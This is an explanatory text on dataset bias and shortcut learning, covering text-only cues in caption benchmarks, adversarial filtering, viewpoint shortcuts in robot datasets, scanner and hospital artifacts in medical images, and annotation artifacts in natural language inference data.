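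But SugarCrepe has cues of its own. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks and tested several models on SugarCrepe without showing them the images. The grammar model used to filter the benchmark scored 52.7% on average, two related models scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and an unrelated language model scored 79.5%. A captioning model that saw no images at test time reached 82.4% after fine-tuning on COCO, the collection that supplied the correct captions. CLIP, which did see the images, scored 72.9%. People wrote the correct captions and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so a model could score higher by learning how COCO's annotators write.

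Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026), in *Whispers from the Neighbors*, gave models other human captions of the same image as additional evidence. They report that this helped on SugarCrepe because the models matched one human description with another, without getting better at relating text to the image.

Caption length is another cue. Some SugarCrepe negatives add an object or an attribute to the correct caption, which almost always makes them longer. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, found that choosing the shorter caption was right about 99% of the time for these types of negatives, but only 51% to 55% for the other five types. A filter for plausibility and grammar does not specifically target this cue.

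An average near 50% can also hide a usable cue. When Udandarao and colleagues scored captions by their average likelihood per word fragment, the language model LLaMA got 52.5% overall, close to chance, but only 16.3% on added objects. A model that had learned to prefer the less likely caption there would have been right 84% of the time.

Some newer tests still contain implausible negatives. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) generated multiple-choice questions from templates, without human checks. One type asks how a whole and its part are related, with wrong options such as a pair of trousers wearing a man. On 500 such questions, six models that accept images and text scored 66% to 95% with a grey rectangle in place of the picture, compared with 33% for guessing. With one of the two prompts, all six scored higher with the grey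 rectangle than with the picture.

Choosing negatives more carefully can reduce the problem considerably. On the human-annotated test set of *HNC* (2026), a collection of hard negative captions, a text-only model scored 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%. But plausibility depends partly on how common something is. A model may reject a caption about red leaves, which are possible, because most leaves are green. If dataset builders avoid every improbable negative, they never test whether the model can recognize when an improbable caption is true.

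A different format removes the advantage of text-only rules. Winoground, an older benchmark, uses two images and two captions made of the same words, and each caption matches a different image. A rule that ignores the images chooses the same caption both times, so it never gets both images right. In Anudeep and Poddar's tests, a standard version of CLIP chose the right caption for both images in 31% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend this kind of matching, along with taking the correct and incorrect captions from the same source.

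### Mining negatives with a model

Later experiments with language tasks support Torralba and Efros's warning that letting a model pick out difficult examples biases a dataset against that model.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied AFLite, a filtering method, on four datasets with 18 models. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of random subsets of the data, discards the examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

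Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also depended on which one was used for filtering, and that model's score fell disproportionately. Human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining examples.

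Keeping only the examples that the filtering model gets wrong is again selection on a collider. The model may get an example wrong because the example is difficult, because its label is doubtful, or because the model has a particular weakness. The filtered test can contain all three kinds of example, so a low score on it doesn't show which of them is responsible.

Filtering a test against one model does not protect it from a better model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice questions about law that its creators filtered until Anthropic's language model Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them correctly from the options alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the same questions correctly, also without seeing the question text.

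### When a combination is missing

Adding negatives is one of several ways to unlink a cue from a label. In the cow example, a developer could also collect 150 more pictures of cows away from grass. That would make 200 such pictures, and a cow would appear in 62% of images with either background. Reweighting can produce the same percentages without new images by counting each of the 50 existing pictures four times. However, the dataset would still contain only 50 distinct pictures of cows away from grass, and a flexible model may memorize them.

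Reweighting stops working altogether when a combination is absent. With a weight w for each group g of images, training minimizes

$$\sum_g w_g \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

If no image shows a cow away from grass, the inner sum for that group is zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. If the collection has images of empty grass, the pure grass rule makes mistakes in training, but the rules "a cow-shaped animal on grass" and "a cow-shaped animal" make none. Reweighting therefore can't favour the second of these, which also works on a beach. Adding more pictures of empty grass doesn't help either, because both rules classify them correctly.

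If the dataset also lacks images of empty grass, even a rule based on grass alone fits the data perfectly, as the background rule does in the 100% version of Waterbirds.

Training on hard negative captions can leave out a combination in the same way. The training data contains many altered captions that are wrong, but few or none that are still correct. A model can therefore learn to treat any altered caption as wrong. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models became oversensitive in this way. Adding captions that a language model had rewritten to describe the same scene did not solve the problem, possibly because small harmless changes were still missing. The rewrites differed a great deal from the originals, while the hard negatives differed only slightly.

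SugarCrepe++, a later version of the benchmark, tests for this by adding a second correct caption to each item and requiring both correct captions to rank above the wrong one. According to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), methods that train on custom hard negatives lose a substantial part of their accuracy on SugarCrepe++.

Sreekumar and Boddeti used synthetic data to study a version of the question of how many examples of a rare combination are enough. Each example was a point in the plane whose position depended on two binary variables, A and B, and the model had to predict A. In most of the data A influenced B, so B's effect on the point's position was a misleading cue. In the rest, they set B independently of A.

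When a straight line could separate the classes, 1% of such independent examples was enough, as long as the model trained on them in separate batches. Ordinary training also worked until their share fell to about 1%. In a harder task, where the correct boundary was complicated and the boundary for B was simple, models relied less on B as the share of independent examples grew, and larger models did better. But when the classes overlapped, so that no rule based on A alone could be perfect, larger models relied on B more, especially when independent examples were scarce. The number of independent examples needed therefore depends on the task and the model as well as the data. Sreekumar and Boddeti always included some independent examples, so their results don't show that a model can do without them.

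### Robot data from separate sources

Large robotics datasets lack many combinations of cue and label, because researchers assemble the datasets from smaller collections that different teams recorded. A robot trained on such data can learn to choose its action from the camera angle. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes. In a simulated scene, they instructed the models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in another part.

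The mechanism is the same as with the farms and towns. The sub-dataset is a common cause of the viewpoint and the task:

viewpoint ← sub-dataset → task

Xing and colleagues assume that viewpoint and task are independent within each sub-dataset, which doesn't prevent a link in the pooled data. They measure the link by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two factors are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, it equals

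$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C is the total entropy, or variety measured in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within the two sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the value falls to one third.

This somewhat overstates what variety can do. Each viewpoint still belongs to only one sub-dataset and rules out all the tasks in the other. The value falls because each sub-dataset now contains more variation that the viewpoint can't predict.

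Overlap between the sub-datasets can weaken the link itself. Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the link, which reaches zero when the two sub-datasets contain all the same viewpoints and tasks. This can hold only if the sub-datasets also contain the shared values in suitable proportions. Farms and towns both produced pictures with and without grass and with and without cows, yet the pooled pictures showed a clear correlation.

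To test these ideas in simulation, Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and object positions. They tested the robot with the viewpoints swapped between the two sets of positions. Models generally relied less on the viewpoint when each sub-dataset was more varied or when the two differed less. More variety in object positions did not help one model, which received no language instructions.

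Adding variety also reduced performance when it created new links between viewpoint and task. One model's success on new pairings fell to zero when the number of viewpoints increased from two to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task. Sharing the ten viewpoints among all the tasks would not have created these links.

The researchers also tried a remedy on a real robot arm, using π0, a model pretrained on a large amount of robot data. They fine-tuned it on two objects, each filmed from a different camera position, and then tested each object from the other position. The robot succeeded 20% of the time. People watched whether it performed the wrong task and gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where lower is better. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0.

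These recordings of the third object gave the model examples in which the camera position changed but the correct task did not, although each original object still appeared from only one position. In another version, the researchers used software to generate the missing combinations, showing each scene as it would look from the other camera. This raised success to 55% and left a shortcut score of 0.15. Real recordings of a different object therefore worked better than artificial images of the missing combinations, at least in this small experiment with a pretrained model.

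## What do cameras, scanners and processing leave in the data?

In the robot experiments, the camera position became a cue because it differed between parts of the data. Other traces of the recording process can become cues in the same way. A photographer chooses the framing and the lens, the sensor adds noise, and software sharpens, resizes and compresses the result. Hospitals and picture agencies put marks on their images, and staff leave rulers or tubes in view. An *acquisition artifact* is a trace that a device, site or processing step leaves in the image, and it falls within what Torralba and Efros called capture bias.

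Like the sunshine in the imaginary bird photographs, such a trace does not harm prediction unless it is correlated with the label. For example, knowing which hospital took an X-ray helps predict pneumonia only if the proportion of pneumonia cases differs between hospitals.

### A source tag and a blue border

PASCAL VOC 2007, one of the six datasets that Torralba and Efros compared, contains a simple example. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a small piece of text in the corner, and such tags are typical of horse pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined two classifiers that both did very well on the test images. Their method divides a model's output f(x) among the pixels, so that the scores R_p of all pixels p add up to the output:

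$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The pixels with the highest scores lay on the horse and its rider for a deep network, but mostly on the tag for a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model.

Cutting the tag out of the images considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from car to horse.

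The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square inputs, so the researchers padded the borders of non-square pictures, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this blue padding to recognize aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. Preprocessing had created the cue, so nobody could have found it by looking through the original photographs.

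### The hospital as a cue

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The researchers attribute the higher rate partly to sicker patients and partly to a looser rule for labelling images as pneumonia.

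The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from both, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the model can get most of these right by recognizing the hospital. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. On images from Indiana, the model scored 0.815.

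To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues assembled five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Exactly 5% of the patients in each dataset had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column of the table shows the calculated result for a rule that uses only the hospital, on test data with the same proportions.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC of a hospital-only rule | Model's AUC on both hospitals | Model's AUC in Indiana |
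|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced dataset, the images still contained traces of the hospitals they came from, but the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. The more unequal the hospitals were, the higher the model scored on internal tests. Its decline in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia.

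A metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right helped identify the hospital. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training on images from a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

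During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive and negative examples from different sources, so an image's source perfectly predicted its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did the same with 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, also did much worse on the first dataset.

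DeGrave and colleagues edited images to test what the models relied on. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, each prediction shifted towards the class in which the new marker was more common. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because the two sources positioned their patients differently.

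Both datasets had this difference in positioning, so a model that relied on it could partly pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that testing at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut.

### Objects in the picture

Some cues are objects that appear in the image for a reason related to the label. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and many X-rays with that label come from patients who already have a drain. A classifier may learn to detect the drain. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could do well at other hospitals, which use the same treatment, and still miss the emergency department patients who need the diagnosis. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) mentions a similar case in which classifiers used heart monitor cables to predict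 atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

Known shortcuts in dermatology include rulers, pen marks and dark image corners, according to *In the Picture*, a review of medical imaging datasets (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025). Ink can become a cue because doctors may draw around a lesion that looks suspicious. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier classifier that rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when the skin beside them had ink on it. This significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles it recognized as harmless. The researchers kept images with surgical markings in their own dataset, which contained only melanomas. Ink can't separate melanomas from moles in such a dataset, but they acknowledge a theoretical risk that doctors outline thicker melanomas more often, which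 would make ink a cue for how advanced a melanoma is.

### Traces that people can't see

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for subtler traces in 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (a representation) used for tasks such as classification or search. They processed images with different settings, then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the representation alone. Encoders trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, retained the most information about the processing. For some of these, the classifier identified the JPEG compression level more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six levels.

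Cameras also left traces in the data. People photograph different things with different cameras, so an image's content could reveal which camera took it. The researchers therefore masked the central 95% of each image to hide its content. With every caption-trained encoder, the linear classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. They tested whether encoders, given one photograph, could find the matching one from the other camera among other images. One encoder was nearly perfect when the other images came from the same type of camera as the match, but it found fewer than 85% of the matches when the other images came from the same type as the given photograph. Similarity in these encoders' representations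 therefore depends partly on the camera.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked why encoders learn this. They suspected an ordinary shortcut, since certain subjects tend to be photographed with certain camera settings. In about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, for example, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

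In one experiment, researchers assigned each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes one of 22 JPEG settings. Every training image got its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers on versions with different values of p. At p = 0, the ResNet's representation revealed almost nothing about JPEG settings. As p grew, it revealed more about them, and also more about resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Strong links between class and JPEG setting lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same link, so a random split of the linked data would have hidden the loss.

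Another experiment varied the strength of existing links between topics and camera settings. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images and measured the link by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. One set was a random selection, with a value of 0.255, and the other two were chosen to have a weaker link (0.166) and a stronger one (0.396). Three types of encoder recognized content worst, and were most affected by camera differences, when trained on the set with the strongest link. The link's strength had a less consistent effect on how well camera settings could be read from the representation.

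The researchers measured interference by classifying each test image by its most similar training images. First they gave the training images of the correct class the same compression as the test image and all other training images a different one. Then they swapped the two compressions and calculated the difference in accuracy between the two setups. For cameras, they used the photograph pairs. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, where JPEG settings and classes are only weakly linked (Cramér's V of 0.047).

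| Remedy | Accuracy on ordinary images | JPEG level identified | Interference from JPEG | Interference from resizing | Interference from camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Extra augmentation | 77.3% | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Correction layer | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The interference is modest for such an extreme test. Augmentation means randomly changing or removing an image's colours, or blurring it, during training. The correction layer is a linear layer added to a trained encoder. The researchers trained this layer to prevent a classifier from identifying the JPEG setting, while keeping the representation close to the original.

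Both remedies also reduced traces other than those of JPEG. The correction layer did so for several widely used encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. It also often improved accuracy on distorted images, drawings and sketches, but sometimes lowered accuracy for DINOv2, which was already less sensitive. Augmentation raised the ResNet's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

Removing these low-level traces is not always desirable, because they can be part of the evidence a task depends on. Networks that had learned strong associations with JPEG compression were better at distinguishing computer-generated images from photographs.

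### Added marks and altered evidence

A metal token and a scanner's effect on contrast may be equally strongly correlated with pneumonia, and a model could use either. But they affect the evidence for the diagnosis differently. Let e be the evidence, such as shadows in the lungs, and d the device. If the device only adds a mark m_d, the image contains both:

$$x = (e,\; m_d)$$

Removing the mark leaves the evidence unchanged. If the device alters how the evidence looks, the image is instead

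$$x = T_d(e)$$

Here no part of the image shows the evidence without the device's effect.

Suppose a spot on a scan has a brightness of 2 in healthy patients and 4 in ill patients on scanner A. Scanner B doubles all values, to 4 and 8. A brightness of 4 then indicates illness on A and health on B, so a model has to take the scanner into account to interpret it. A model trained only on A would classify every healthy patient on B as ill, even if the share of ill patients were the same on both scanners. Differences between scanners can therefore cause errors without any correlation between scanner and label. Causal taxonomies call this presentation disparity.

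Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues draw a related distinction between local artifacts, such as text or a drain, and global ones that the imaging process leaves throughout the image. The two distinctions often sort artifacts the same way, but not always. The inverted colours in the Mount Sinai emergency images affect every pixel, yet inverting them again restores the evidence. A chest drain is local, but it may hide part of the lung. A developer choosing a remedy needs to know whether the trace can be undone without losing evidence.

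### Where the remedies fail

Cropping works well for a mark that lies apart from the evidence, such as the tag on the horse pictures. It can't hide the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, because it can be identified from most regions of the image. Masking everything except the lungs has the same limitation. Bassi and Attux segmented the lungs in their COVID-19 system and still observed database bias (*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*). If a mark overlaps the evidence, as ink on a mole does, masking it also removes some of the evidence. Neither cropping nor masking corrects changes in the appearance of what remains.

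Combining methods may work better. Boland and colleagues describe a pneumonia study by Ahmed and colleagues (2022) in which normalizing, cropping and rotating chest X-rays significantly reduced the influence of bias on internal and external tests. But Boland and colleagues note that this requires knowing the likely shortcuts in advance.

Augmentation can break the link between a known mark and the label, for example by pasting the source tag onto pictures of every class. Random occlusion is less reliable, because it may leave the mark visible and hide a small sign of disease. When the device alters the evidence itself, augmentation can expose the model to many versions of that effect. Blurring and colour changes reduced the accuracy of the ResNet in *Invisible Shortcuts* by only about one point, but everyday objects are recognizable without fine texture or exact colours. If a diagnosis depends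 on texture or colour, the same augmentation could remove the evidence. Stojnić and colleagues also found that blur alone did little to counter camera traces.

Harmonization converts images from different devices to a common appearance. It doesn't remove a printed mark, but it can correct altered evidence if the right correction is known. In the scanner example, halving all of B's values solves the problem. Estimating the correction from patients' images is risky because the proportion of ill patients may differ between scanners. If 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's are ill, the average brightness is 3.8 on A and 4.4 on B. Matching the averages would multiply B's values by 0.86 instead of 0.5. Healthy patients on B would then have a brightness of about 3.5, and a threshold of 3, halfway between A's two values, would classify them all as ill. Scanning the same reference object on both machines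 would give the right factor regardless of the patients' health, but no correction can restore detail that a device didn't record.

When every positive example comes from one source and every negative example from another, it may be impossible even to estimate a correction. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this rules out unsupervised domain adaptation, which tries to learn representations that contain no information about the source. Because source and label coincide, removing information about the source also removes information about the label.

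Collecting data from several sites helps against added marks only if the sites have roughly similar shares of positive cases. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the model learned a shortcut when the two pooled hospitals had unequal shares, but not when the shares were balanced. For altered evidence, the training data also needs both ill and healthy patients from each scanner, and a new hospital's scanner may still change the image in a way absent from that data. Adding hospitals can't remove the chest-drain shortcut if they all supply images of treated patients, because removing it requires images taken before treatment.

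How carefully people assemble the data also matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found differences in sharpness and contrast between the COVID-19 images and the other images in COVIDx, a public dataset built by computer scientists. It found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

Checking for all this requires records that are often missing. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues warn that poorly documented datasets may not name the scanner, and that merging datasets can create shortcuts. Information found later may not reach users either. The chest X-ray dataset CheXpert was released without a datasheet, and its original page doesn't link to the one that some of its creators published afterwards. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues have started a public database that links 16 datasets to 24 later findings and additions,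 such as known shortcuts and new annotations. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents AutoQC, a free tool that summarizes and standardizes large collections of chest X-rays and selects images for people to check.

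## What do labels and annotators add?

The people who label a dataset can also create cues. Torralba and Efros treated this as a single problem, label bias, because the annotators of their photographs only named what they saw. In many language datasets, annotators also write the text, so their habits can affect both the text and the labels.

*Label bias* means that people define or assign labels differently for the same kind of input. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 clearly show pneumonia and 100 are doubtful. One hospital labels the doubtful cases as pneumonia and the other doesn't, so their pneumonia rates are 20% and 10%, and any trace of the hospital in the image helps predict the label. If radiologists relabel all 2,000 images by one rule, the rates become equal and the trace no longer helps predict the label. Zech and colleagues suspected such a difference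 at Mount Sinai, although relabeling would not remove the part of the gap in rates that came from sicker patients. Causal taxonomies call labeling differences between groups *annotation disparity*.

An *annotation artifact* is a cue that people put into the input while writing or marking an example for a given label. The standard case comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

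If a sentence pair containing the word "not" is correctly labeled a contradiction, relabeling it will change neither the label nor the word. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) points out that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect. The problem is the mix of examples, because workers use "not" far more often for contradictions than for the other labels. Workers get the label before they choose the words, so the label itself produces the cue, without any need for a common cause or selection. Similarly, correcting the diagnosis of a suspicious mole doesn't remove the ink drawn around it.

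### Guessing from half the input

Gururangan and colleagues looked for such cues with a partial-input baseline, a classifier given only part of each example. Theirs used counts of words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same test with a neural network. Both teams used SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, which has one test set from the same genres as the training data (matched) and one from other genres (mismatched).

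| Dataset | Always choosing the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The hypotheses show how workers saved effort. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or a reason. For contradictions, they used negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because many of the pictures behind the premises showed dogs. Length was also a cue. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

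Some of the annotators' habits may have come from their instructions. The guidelines for SNLI gave one worked example, about two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence described animals outdoors, and the neutral sentence described puppies running to catch a stick. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

None of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Deleting a short list of suspicious words would therefore leave most of the bias in place.

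Gururangan and colleagues tested how much ordinary models benefit from artifacts by dividing the test examples into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group, 72.7% on the second, and 86.5% on SNLI as a whole. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But in the second group the hypothesis tends to suggest a wrong label, so a model has to overcome misleading cues as well as do without helpful ones. A model that relied only on the cues the classifier used would score close to zero there, so a score of 72.7% suggests that the best model had learned a good deal about how the two sentences relate.

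Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and grouped them by how they were made. In SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote the hypotheses. In five others, people only judged ready-made pairs. On the test sets of those five, a model given only the hypothesis did at most 6.5 points better than always choosing the most common label, and on three of them it chose that label every time. This fits the distinction between writing and labeling, but Poliak and colleagues caution that they found no general trend by method of construction.

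The main exception is SPR, a dataset that researchers generated by applying templates to older annotations. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system. One of its hypotheses is about whether a judge was aware of a dismissal, and a reader could guess the answer from general knowledge because judges usually are. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. A high partial-input score shows that part of the input predicts the label, but not whether the reason is a writer's habit or a fact about the world.

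A low score can also mislead. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI's development set and found that three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored about 35%, no better than always guessing the most common label. The paper interprets this as unbiased guessing. But the models had been trained on complete pairs, so the test measures how they react to an unfamiliar kind of input, and the missing premise may simply have disrupted their predictions. The result doesn't show that they ignore the artifacts when a premise is present. Training a model on hypotheses alone would instead test how well the dataset's hypotheses predict its labels.

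### Recognizing the writer

Some habits are specific to one annotator. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people had written most of the questions in each of the two multiple-choice datasets, and one worker had written 24% of OpenBookQA.

Geva and colleagues first added the writer's identifier to each example. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. In MultiNLI, each worker wrote hypotheses for all three labels, so the identifier alone should carry little information about the label. It probably helped by letting the model use patterns specific to each writer.

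A model can often tell who wrote an example without being given the writer's identifier. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognize the five most productive writers in each dataset and measured success by F1, which reaches 1 when the model finds all of a writer's examples and attributes no one else's to them. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 for MultiNLI.

Next, they split the data by annotator, so that nobody wrote both training and test examples. They did this for five groups of five less productive annotators. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with random splits of the same size. On the other two datasets, it was lower for some groups and higher for others.

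To check whether a productive writer's questions were simply hard, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples from the test set to the training set, and removed other training examples to keep its size constant. If they were, this should have made little difference. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for both question datasets but barely changed for MultiNLI.

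The individual habits of MultiNLI's writers are therefore weak, yet a model can still guess the labels from the hypothesis alone far more often than chance. The 380 writers must share many habits, and splitting the data by annotator can't reveal these because the held-out writers have them too. Hiring more writers dilutes personal quirks but not the habits everyone picks up from the same instructions. Text from another source can expose shared habits. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, notes that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

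### Should any single word predict the label?

If "nobody" shouldn't indicate a contradiction, should "amazing" indicate a positive film review? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, say no, at least when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. Their reason is that a competent reader knows "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't decide on that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task where no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means

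$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

They then model a biased writer as someone who starts from balanced data but discards negative examples containing the word x_i with probability r_i. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share of positive ones is

$$\frac{1}{2 - r_i}$$

At r_i = 0.5, this is 67%. The formula doesn't include dataset size, so collecting more examples in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

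Gardner and colleagues use this to test for artifacts. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of these occurrences goes with one label, they calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, a third for SNLI. After their correction for testing 28,000 words at once, z has to reach about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must therefore go with one label in about 57% of cases to count as an artifact, while 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. By this standard, SNLI has many more artifacts than earlier studies had listed, including words as ordinary as "for" and "to".

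These slight imbalances seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words as input and compared words with high and low z-scores. Words with high scores raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 points on SNLI. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers admit, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

They also analysed local edits, in which people change a few words of an existing example and then label the result. Under strong independence assumptions, editing removes the bias if it changes the label half the time for each feature. Results from two datasets fit this prediction. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a given word changed the label about 43% of the time (the median over words), and almost no word still counted as an artifact afterwards. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed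 the label, and the edited reviews had as many artifacts as the originals. People probably reversed the reviews by replacing words like "amazing" with equally strong cues for the other label.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words is too little, but that extending the balancing to phrases can be too much. Their example has four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so single words are balanced. A model can still memorize the four word pairs, and a rule that treats "very good" as positive then fails on "not very good". Context can reverse the meaning of a phrase as well as a word, so the reason for balancing single words also applies to pairs and longer phrases. But once every combination up to the length of the longest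 text is balanced, nothing in the text predicts the label, which leaves a model nothing to learn.

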